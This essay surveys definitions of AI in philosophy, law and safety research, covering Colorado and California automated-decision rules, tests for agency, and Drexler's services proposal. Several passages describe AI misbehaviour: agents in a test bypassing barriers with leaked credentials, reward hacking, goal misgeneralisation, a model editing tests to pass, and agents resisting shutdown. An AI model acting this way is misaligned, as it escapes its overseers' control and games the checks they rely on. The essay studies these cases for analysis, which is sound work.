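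Another reply is to accept the breadth and add a condition on use. A rule might apply only to systems that use a listed method and also help decide who gets a job or a loan. The ice-cream forecast would then count as AI, but its owner would have no obligations under the rule. This solves most of the problem of over-inclusion. However, the condition on use now determines most of what the rule covers, so a critic could fairly ask whether the rule still needs to mention AI. The list would serve only to exclude decisions that people make by hand or with software as simple as a mailing list.

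### The five test systems by method

Checked against ISO/IEC's overview, four of the five test systems use a method that it lists.

| System | Method | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One fixed rule | No, unless a single if-then rule is enough |
| Chess program | Adversarial search | Yes |
| Medical expert system | If-then rules from specialists | Yes |
| Credit scorecard | Logistic regression | Yes |
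| Chatbot | Deep neural network | Yes |

The chess program and the expert system score very low on universal intelligence, and both fail Wang's definition. But judged by their methods, they are clear examples of AI. Most researchers who built such programs would have agreed, and on this point the technique-based view fits the history of the field better than its rivals do.

Like the thermostat, the Expert Group's cleaning robot follows a single rule, which is to clean if the floor is dirty and otherwise stay still. But the robot must first interpret a picture to determine whether the floor is dirty, whereas the thermostat's sensor provides a usable number directly. A thermostat that used a camera to detect whether people looked cold would qualify as AI, even if its heating rule never changed.

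People are most likely to disagree about the scorecard, because the statistician who made it may never have thought of it as AI. But ISO/IEC's overview also defines the perceptron, a neural network with a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a function that always rises or always falls. Logistic regression does the same thing, and the overview treats the two as relatives that differ in how they fit their weights. So the scorecard is very nearly a neural network of the smallest possible size, and the chatbot is one with billions of weights. Anyone who wants to separate them has to use a criterion other than the family of method, such as the number of weights, the amount of training or what the finished system can do.

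## The view that AI names no single thing

Agent-based and technique-based definitions both rest on the assumption that the chess program, the credit scorecard and the chatbot have something in common that the right wording could capture. Some critics, including the linguist Emily M. Bender, think these systems share little more than a label. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has". She declines to define it and instead describes how people have used the idea.

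### One label for many machines

The label "AI" covers programs that predict the shape of a protein, pick chess moves, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same face and generate text. It also covers some that purport to tell from a photograph whether a person is a criminal. Bender's examples run from a 1952 speech transcription system to a 2021 protein predictor. She considers these separate systems, "all purpose-built" even when they use similar components, and thinks the shared name creates the illusion of a single technology that can learn flexibly enough to do all of this. A hospital manager who has read that AI can predict protein shapes might therefore expect too much of an AI product that sorts emergency patients.

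Bender also argues that the term was marketing from the start. In her account, the Dartmouth proposers needed one name for the varied problems they wanted to work on. It had to appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics, the neighbouring field associated with Norbert Wiener. The field's later history partly supports her argument. American and British funders cut back after critical reports in 1966 and 1973. During such "AI winters", researchers kept working on text processing, planning and theorem proving, often without calling it AI.

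But a term coined to attract money can still refer to something real. Bender accepts that AI names a research field with its own conferences and journals, so her claim is only about the technologies.

She expects definitions to fail unless they concern specific technologies, because they rely either on human intelligence, which she considers ill-defined, or on a vague likeness to people. Such a likeness leaves unclear whether a machine is AI if it does one thing that only people could do before, or only if it can do everything people can. This is a fair objection to much of what companies and policymakers say, but it doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which doesn't refer to people.

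More exact terms cover fewer systems. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) use the term "probabilistic automation systems". It fits the chatbot but not the chess program, which finds its moves without probabilities. These critics don't see this as a drawback, because they don't think one term should cover both.

The argument also applies to AI's opponents. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that people who protest against AI as if it were a single agent inadvertently reinforce corporate hype and power. By that reasoning, a campaigner who objects to police use of face matching should name face matching rather than AI.

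### Words that mislead regulators

In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he now preferred "super intelligence" to "AI", and that whoever wins it wins. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) cites the speech as the latest example of vocabulary that distorts understanding, misdirects public concern and derails policy. Researchers already reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts, so applying Trump's preferred term to current products would assume that those products have reached that level.

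Sinha borrows Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase word" for intelligence because people use the word for many separate processes, such as reasoning, perception and planning. Other words that describe AI in human terms also mislead. A chatbot produces true and false statements by the same operation, predicting likely text. Yet when it invents a court case, companies and newspapers call the error a "hallucination", which suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it. A regulator who regards such errors as lapses might ask the developer to fix them, while one who regards them as a normal result of the method might require lawyers to check every citation.

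The objection seems right about "hallucination", and it does not depend on Sinha's stronger and more disputed claim that a language model has no concept of truth. It is less convincing for phrases such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency". Sinha complains that reporters used them after AI agents in a test bypassed its barriers and used leaked credentials to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The phrases may well suggest a humanlike rebel, but the agents did get past the barriers, and a safety rule has to deal with that whatever it is called.

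### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett argues that legislators should not use the term AI to set the scope of a law. He derives six requirements for legal definitions, four from principles that bind legislators in the EU or the United States and two from good legislative practice. Under one of the binding principles, American courts can strike down a statute if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". He then judges existing definitions of AI as a group.

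In 2019 the British government's Office for AI defined AI as the use of digital technology to create systems that can perform "tasks commonly thought to require intelligence". Applying Schuett's requirements to this example gives roughly these results.

| Requirement | Origin | Result for the British definition |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Proportionality | Fails. People think chess requires intelligence, so the harmless chess program is covered. |
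| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | Fails. A program that wrongly stops benefit payments after a simple sum may fall outside. |
| Precise | Legal certainty; the American vagueness doctrine | Fails. The credit scorecard only adds up points, but it does a job that once took a bank manager's judgement. |
| Understandable | The same two principles | Debatable. The words are ordinary, but readers may picture robots from films. |
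| Practicable | Good legislative practice | Doubtful. A court would need evidence of what people commonly think. |
| Flexible | Good legislative practice | Doubtful, because common opinion changes. |

Schuett judges definitions of AI less harshly on flexibility, because some have lasted for decades. He sets aside the AI effect because it changes what people call AI, not what a written definition covers. But it can change what the British definition covers, because that definition depends on common opinion. As machines make a task routine, fewer people may think it requires intelligence, and the definition would then cover less without anyone amending it.

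Instead of defining AI, Schuett would have legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and define its main causes. He sorts these into three kinds:

- technical approaches, or how a system is made. A program that learns from rewards, for instance, may exploit loopholes in the reward or do damage on the way to its goal.
- applications, or what people use it for, such as driving a car or recognising faces.
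- capabilities, or what it can do. An assistant that can buy products needs different rules from one that only reminds its owner of birthdays.

No one kind is enough by itself. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but they pose very different risks. Schuett therefore combines them, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples). He thought the EU's 2021 draft AI Act already took much the same approach. In his view, its general definition of AI was an "empty shell", and its annexes of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the Act covered.

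The rule in his own example would also not cover a supplier that trained its software without labelled photographs, although a wrongly identified suspect would be no better off. Naming the technique makes the rule more precise, but here naming only the use would probably be safer.

### Laws about automated decisions

Two American states, Colorado and California, now regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT) without defining AI. Colorado's governor signed the state's new law on 14 May 2026, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 law on "artificial intelligence systems", and developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027. California's rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on ADMT.

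The wording in the table comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, in which the agency answers public comments on its rules.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "a technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" | "any technology that processes personal information and uses computation" |
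| Outputs named | "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores, or other information" | None |
| Role in the decision | "used to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination concerning an individual" | "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" |
| When the main duties apply | The technology materially influences a "consequential decision" | A business uses it to make a "significant decision" |
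| Fields covered | Education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care, essential government services | Education, jobs, housing, finance, health care |

The most important difference is the role the system plays in the decision. Suppose a bank in each state uses the same credit scorecard with a cut-off of 80 points. If software rejects everyone below 80, both definitions cover it. If a loan officer considers the score alongside the applicant's other papers and can overrule it, Colorado's definition still covers the scorecard, and the duties apply if the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

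California's rules don't cover the scorecard if a human is really involved in the decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the key test: whether the business makes the decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, the officer must know how to interpret the score, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Neither state's definition depends on whether the scorecard is AI. The National Law Review notes that California's rules can cover basic rule-based credit scoring, and even a calculator or spreadsheet that replaces a human decision. In Colorado, a bank that turns down an applicant must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can also ask the bank to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. These rights are equally useful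 whether the bank used a points card or a neural network. Some lenders can meet the notice duties through existing federal credit notices.

The same chatbot may be covered or not, depending on how it is used. Colorado exempts software that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms forbid that use. But an employer who has a chatbot rank job applicants, and interviews only those at the top, is using it to influence who gets a job. The thermostat and the chess program are outside both laws because they make no decisions about people. This is close to what Schuett wanted, since harmless programs are excluded without anyone having to decide how intelligent they are.

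Colorado's law still refers to techniques, however. It exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis, but only if they "do not use machine learning, foundation models, or large language models". If a landlord uses a spreadsheet to fit a line to past tenants' incomes and late payments, then ranks new applicants with it, the exemption may depend on whether fitting a line is machine learning. The same problem makes an ice-cream seller's sales forecast count as AI under some lists of techniques.

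California dropped the term AI from its privacy rules, but not because it had accepted the sceptics' argument. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the rules no longer needed a definition of AI because they no longer used the term. They still apply to personal information that AI processes. StateScoop, a news site, reports that the change followed pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups not to overregulate the AI market. One member of the public feared that companies would now claim their software was AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that a definition still in the rules covers any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI.

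Another change to the draft left a more serious gap. The draft had also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the agency narrowed this to technology that replaces them. Critics pointed out that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, and that companies had used token human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring software. Aspen Digital warned that an earlier federal bill would similarly let firms describe their processes as less automated than they were. The California agency answers that a business can't certify itself exempt from the rules, because a reviewer has to spend the time needed to analyse the output. That standard is sensible, but to check it an inspector would have to find out what the loan officer did with each file, which is harder than establishing whether the scorecard contains a neural network.

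Each state also leaves out some important decisions. California removed insurance and criminal justice from its list to make the rules easier to implement. Colorado excludes advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention.

Laws of this kind also don't cover harms that don't come from a decision about a particular person. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may not have made any decision about the person's access to care. The definitions also exclude a program that helps criminals break into a power company's computers and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that ADMT rules depend on how people use a system, while laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) depend on the models themselves. A government worried about both discrimination and catastrophe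 would need both kinds of law.

### The case for keeping the category

Plenty of useful categories have no exact boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Judges can settle such cases by asking what the ban is for, without concluding that "vehicle" is meaningless. Biologists likewise study species even though they disagree about how to define one, partly because a test based on interbreeding doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing.

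Sinha's article can support the same reply. It describes AI as a "family resemblance" concept, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for things that share overlapping similarities but no single feature common to all. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has analysed privacy in this way, and the law still protects privacy. Researchers also seem to agree to some extent on what counts as AI. Nearly all those surveyed by Krafft and colleagues counted Siri as AI, and none counted binoculars. That result would be hard to explain if the term had no settled meaning at all.

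Schuett accepts that courts manage with imprecise words, but thinks "AI" is close to the extreme of imprecision. If legislators leave it vague, judges will have to define it case by case, and their definition will have to meet the same six requirements. He allows that lawyers in common law countries may be happier with this than he is. His answer is stronger for AI than it would be for vehicles, because few things that people take into parks are borderline vehicles, whereas simple scoring and statistical software is a borderline case of AI and is used everywhere. The comparison with vehicles shows that a word can have meaning without an exact definition, but not that "AI" is a good word to base legal duties on.

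General-purpose systems are a bigger difficulty for the sceptics' alternative. A rule about uses works well for a scorecard, which has only one use. The developer of a large language model cannot list everything that customers will do with it, and a defect in the model may affect thousands of products. Colorado deals with this by placing many duties on the business that uses the technology. A developer's duties cover the consequential uses for which it marketed or configured the product, and any it later learns of that fit the intended and contracted uses. This is fair to developers, but it comes too late for some dangers. If a model can help people make weapons, officials will want to know before anyone has used it for that.

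Schuett concedes that defining applications seems less fruitful for a future system with human-level ability across most tasks, and he doubts that anyone can define such generality precisely enough for a law. He suggests naming capabilities that could lead to that generality, such as an agent's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance. But a law can deal with general-purpose models without defining AI as a whole. Bender could consistently accept a rule for one specified kind of language model, since she objects to grouping that model with chess programs and protein predictors.

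The category may also have become more unified. Bender distinguishes three kinds of generalization. In the first, a system works on data it hasn't seen before. In the second, one type of algorithm learns different tasks from different data. In the third, a single algorithm learns as flexibly as people do. She accepts the second kind but insists that each system trained for a specific task remains specialised. She is much more critical of the third. She thinks researchers have mistaken very large datasets and collections of varied tests for evidence of general ability.

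The second kind already connects several of her examples. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for translation in 2017. Today's chatbots also use it, and the 2021 protein predictor on her list uses a modified form of the transformer's central mechanism, which lets each part of an input draw on every other part. These are still separate systems, as she says, but they have much more in common than a translator and a chess program did in 1990.

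A current chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and explain a chess position using the same trained parameters, so "purpose-built" describes it poorly. Language models' success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that flexible learning is more than an illusion created by a shared name, though it doesn't establish that they generally learn as flexibly as people do.

A family of neural networks and the general-purpose models built from them have become more unified, however. They are only part of what people call AI, so a definition based on them would be clearer than most but would leave out the expert system and the chess program.

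## Must AI be an agent? What the answer does to safety research

People who keep the term AI still disagree about whether an AI system has to be an agent. The same language model might translate a letter for one customer and spend an afternoon repairing a website for another, but most people would call it an agent only when it repairs the website. The question matters to safety researchers because a system that pursues goals can go wrong in ways that a system that only translates can't.

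### Why a thermostat passes for an agent

Legg and Hutter's framework cannot settle whether AI must be an agent, because it counts any rule that maps histories to actions as an agent. That includes a thermostat's rule and even a stone's, which is to do nothing whatever happens.

Definitions in words are almost as broad. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven from computer science. The oldest, from the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, covers anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The thermostat qualifies because it has a sensor and a switch. A 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser adds that an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda" and so affects what it will sense later. The thermostat warms the room and then senses the warmer air, so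 it could fail this definition only for lacking an agenda of its own.

Requiring a goal excludes very little, because anyone can invent a goal for anything. A stone's goal might be to stay where it is. Any system can be described as perfectly maximising a score that awards one point whenever the system does what its rule prescribes and none otherwise.

Some recent papers add a condition that excludes the thermostat as an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an agent to appraise what is significant, while a thermostat only compares the temperature with a setting. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, reports that some of them follow Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that standard, the thermostat has no autonomy and the chess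 program has hardly any. A language model is difficult to place because its developers chose the training text but not what the network learned from it.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. He proposed that the stance is justified when it predicts behaviour better or more simply than a mechanical description does.

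*Agents and Devices* (2018) discusses examples from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why that path is a parabola. For a game-playing computer, a description in terms of goals is more useful. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

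The thermostat falls between the two. The rule "turn the heating on at 19.5 and off at 20.5" and the goal "keep the room near 20" are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

By the same reasoning, a language model qualifies as an agent even when it only predicts text. We can describe its behavior in one line, "It writes whatever would plausibly come next", whereas a mechanical description takes billions of numbers. The stance is even more useful when the model has tools and works over many steps. Suppose a programmer gives it a faulty program, a set of tests and permission to edit files. If we assume it wants the tests to pass, we can predict that it will read the error message, change the code, run the tests again and try something else if they fail, which nobody could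 predict from the weights.

However, more than one goal usually fits a system's behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which develops a mathematical theory of systems that behave as if they were agents, notes that such interpretations are not unique. For example, "it wants the tests to pass" and "it wants to repair the program" predict the same behaviour until the model finds that it can edit the tests. Before that happens, a safety researcher needs to know which description is right, but past behaviour that fits both can't show this.

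The stance can also lead people to give credit for luck. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Someone who looks only at what the rock does could call it an excellent device for reducing the flow of water.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

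Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is

- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right;
- 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it chooses left.

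Now the experimenter changes how the world works and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, left becomes the better choice. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, left is also the better choice, because choosing left usually takes the mouse to the right. A mouse that switches sides in both cases is choosing according to the consequences.

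The same kind of experiment can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Its interest in the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm and prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

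Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. When the room falls to 19.5 °C, the thermostat switches the cooler on, which makes the room colder, so the cooler keeps running indefinitely. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its engineers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it counts as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts a definition based on this one, also classes the thermostat's decisions as merely reactive.

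Kenton and colleagues treat programs that learn from rewards in the same way. They count the training process as an agent, because it would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but generally not the trained program, because its behaviour no longer changes.

They do not apply the test to language models, but it extends to them fairly easily. A model that only predicts text resembles the thermostat. It never observes the effects of its words, so it can't adapt when those effects change, although its developers could train it differently. The same model can observe results if it has tools. If the command for moving files begins to delete them, the model may list the folder, find the files missing and use another command. It has then adapted to a change in what its actions do, even though its weights are unchanged.

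Whether the model counts as an agent depends on whether the record of events is treated as an input to its behaviour or as the experience that shapes it. If the record is an input, the model's rule never changes, because it always maps the whole record to the next action. But the same is true of the mouse if its brain is described as a fixed procedure for learning from experience. Treating the record as experience seems better for judging danger, because a system that can find a way round a broken command may also find a way round a barrier.

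### Agency by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't look for a boundary. They score systems from 0 to 5 on four scales:

- autonomy, or how far a system can act without outside direction (legislators use the same word in their own way);
- efficacy, or how much it can change its environment, with more weight for physical environments than for simulated ones or those it affects only through people;
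- goal complexity, from a single direct goal to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order;
- generality, or the range of tasks it can do.

They score four systems. The thermostat's row in the table is an estimate from their descriptions of each level.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat (estimate) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
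| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The thermostat is a minimal agent on this account, because the scales exclude only things that have no goal or can't affect their surroundings. Its efficacy score is higher than ChatGPT-3.5's, because a system that makes even limited changes to the physical world scores 3, while one that works only through people's decisions needs a larger influence to reach that level. A chatbot that advises millions of people surely affects the world more than a thermostat that warms one room, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that these weightings may need adjusting.

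The two language models differ on every scale except generality. The newer model's better reasoning explains part of the difference, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. A safety assessment of the model alone can therefore stop being accurate once a customer connects it to a new tool, such as a bank account.

### What researchers look for

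People who worry about advanced AI often base their arguments on the idea that it will be an agent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarise the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they will get better at pursuing distant goals through long sequences of unsupervised actions. Their goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all tend to accumulate them.

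Two kinds of training failure suggest how a system might get a bad goal in the first place.

- In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong thing. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles and hit the same targets again and again.
- In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a goal that merely coincided with it during training. One program practised on game levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

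Resistance to correction follows from the same reasoning. Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 0.9 if it keeps running and 0.1 if someone stops it. Preventing the interruption raises its expected reward, whatever the reward is for, unless its designers have found a way to make it accept being stopped, which researchers call corrigibility.

A thermostat can have a bad goal too, such as 35 °C, but anyone can turn the dial back because the thermostat will never change its behaviour to stop them. The causal test therefore identifies the feature that makes loss of control possible, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales help estimate how much damage could follow.

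The causal test can also find goals that designers didn't know they had built in. Critics suspect that recommendation systems push users towards extreme views, since people with extreme views click more predictably. Some researchers proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, and argued that this would remove any incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions began to respond differently to what they saw, the predicted clicks would change and so would the recommendations, which means the system would still be adapting to how it influences people.

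Someone who defines AI by its techniques will start with other systems and find other problems, which can arise without the system having a goal. The credit scorecard has no long-term goals and resists nothing. But if the bank's old loan officers turned down most applicants from one district, the records contain few borrowers from there, and the points fitted to those records may treat good applicants from that district unfairly for years. A neural network that recognises pedestrians well in sunshine may miss them in snow. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify it.

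Researchers have combined the two sets of problems for about a decade. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety began with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed general AI as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned their concerns into five technical problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the reward), overseeing systems whose work is hard to check, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. The first four mostly concern systems that act, but the fifth arises for any trained model, including a scorecard used on applicants who no longer resemble those in its training data.

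### Drexler's alternative: services instead of agents

The argument from agency assumes that somebody will build advanced AI as an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that nobody needs to. He thought researchers had pictured superintelligence as an idealised human decision-maker instead of looking at how people develop and use AI, mostly to perform particular tasks.

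Drexler called his alternative "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The agents that worry safety researchers instead pursue open-ended goals for an unlimited period. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. Larger jobs could combine several services. In battery design, one service might propose materials, another predict how they would perform and a third search for hazards, while engineers decide what to build.

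The usual reply is that such a collection would lack general intelligence, since somebody has to build a new service for each new task. Drexler answered that AI can also take over the tasks involved in building services. If one service can develop others on request, the whole collection can eventually do anything a general agent could. AI could also speed up its own development this way, without any single system rewriting itself. EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the text of a talk by Drexler, describes agents as useful products of this technology rather than its centre.

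He also argued that a system trained with rewards does not necessarily seek them. This fits Kenton and colleagues' distinction between a training process, which adapts to get more reward, and the finished program, which may not.

Critics mostly doubted that people would be content with services. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) gives the example of a business owner who wants a very large empire. The owner cannot manage every company in it, and so invests in many and rewards each for maximising long-term profit, without specifying how much it should spend on research. An AI system that replaced one of these companies would have an open-ended goal and no fixed budget, which would break Drexler's limits. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* accepts that advanced AI need not be agentic on Drexler's model, but notes that there may be pressures towards agency.

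Drexler had conceded much of this. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, reads him as assuming that someone will eventually build a dangerous general agent, if only for fun. Drexler hoped that people would already have superhuman services to detect and contain it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum discussion, quotes his later statement that dangerous agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably" in a world of services. The discussion also offers the reasonable defence that if researchers learned to build safe agents, someone could probably use the same methods to build unsafe ones, so the danger is not an objection to services in particular.

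A more theoretical objection is that long tasks require something like wanting. A system that completes a month-long project has to keep overcoming obstacles, and doing so reliably looks much like having a goal. In the debate under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, some participants answer that language models don't want anything in the relevant sense. One reply is that the models may lack consistent preferences by themselves but acquire them when a prompt or the surrounding software gives them a goal. On this view, the agent is the whole system rather than the model alone, as it is under the causal test.

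Drexler has kept to his view since language models became widespread. In a four-year retrospective, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he again described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) added that every intelligence people have known arose through evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about what intelligence must be like.

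The AI agents that companies began selling in large numbers around 2025 give both sides some support. His report had claimed that general agents would offer no compelling value, but the industry clearly expected customers to want systems that act for themselves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025, that Microsoft added agents to its business products, and that Anthropic gave its Claude model the ability to operate a computer by moving the cursor and clicking. (Salesforce's figure was a target, not a count.)

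However, most of these products are closer to services than the word "agent" suggests. A customer who asks one to repair a program within an hour has limited both its task and its time. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* also lists the ability to coordinate with other agents and systems in pipelines as an attribute of agentic AI, which is much like Drexler's picture. The same product can be a service by LessWrong's definition and an agent by the causal test, because LessWrong's definition concerns the limits on the product's task, while the causal test concerns how the product behaves within those limits.

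More worrying for Drexler's proposal, a bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded methods. The AI agents that reached Hugging Face's servers during a test had no open-ended goal such as maximising profit for ever. The proposal therefore needs limits on what a system can access as well as on what people ask it to do. Drexler argued for restricting resources and information, but a customer who wants a program repaired quickly has a reason to give the system more access than it needs.

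### Which harms count as AI safety?

If AI includes scorecards and image classifiers as well as agents, AI safety might include everything that can go wrong with them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this broad view. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophes. They argue that the field's boundary influences who works together, what gets funding and whom governments consult.

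Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined what safety researchers had published. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for stages in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers after dropping those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow field.

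They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, from most to least common:

1. noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data;
2. lack of monitoring, including networks that nobody can interpret;
3. system misspecification, such as poor modelling choices;
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with human preferences;
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn by trial and error;
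6. adversarial attacks;
7. conditions that change over time;
8. undesirable behaviour, including agents that modify themselves or resist correction.

The few papers on existential risk belong to the last type. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce risk, and a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction.

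This is good evidence that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence of the field's priorities. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. The review mostly left out preprints and entirely left out forums such as LessWrong, where researchers who worry about extreme risks publish much of their work, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The ranking also makes agents look more marginal than they are, because conflicting goals and unsafe exploration are separate categories in the middle of the list.

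A later study by the same researchers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), reduces the first problem. It added 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and research groups and from individual researchers, bringing the safety collection to 1,780, and compared that collection with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. One of the researchers assigned each paper up to three categories based on its title and abstract. System misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most common risk in the larger safety collection. The choice of sources probably explains part of this change, but the categories and the method of assigning them had also changed.

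Safety and ethics research still have separate concerns. Tampering with rewards, self-improving agents and secret cooperation between agents appeared almost only in safety papers, and workplace management by algorithm, data collection without consent and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions almost only in ethics papers. But both fields studied unexplainable systems, unreliable tests, changing data, malicious use and weak governance. A method for finding out why a network reached its answer could help both a rejected loan applicant and a researcher who suspects a model of deception.

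Some people who work on extreme risks think the wider scope harms their cause. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes Yudkowsky saying that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, wanted people to name the danger they mean. Albergotti compares a single field for all AI harms to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. He also expects that disputes over diversity would weaken support for preventing nuclear or biological disasters.

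*Alignment and Safety, Part One*, by a long-standing member of the field, says that researchers concerned with extinction diluted the term "AI safety" themselves. In this account, they adopted the term around 2015 and deliberately broadened it to include problems like self-driving cars crashing, because that made their own work more respectable. The broader meaning caught on so well that some of them needed a new term, "AI existential safety", for what they had originally meant. The article adds that political opponents now associate AI safety with "wokeness" and use that to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction too.

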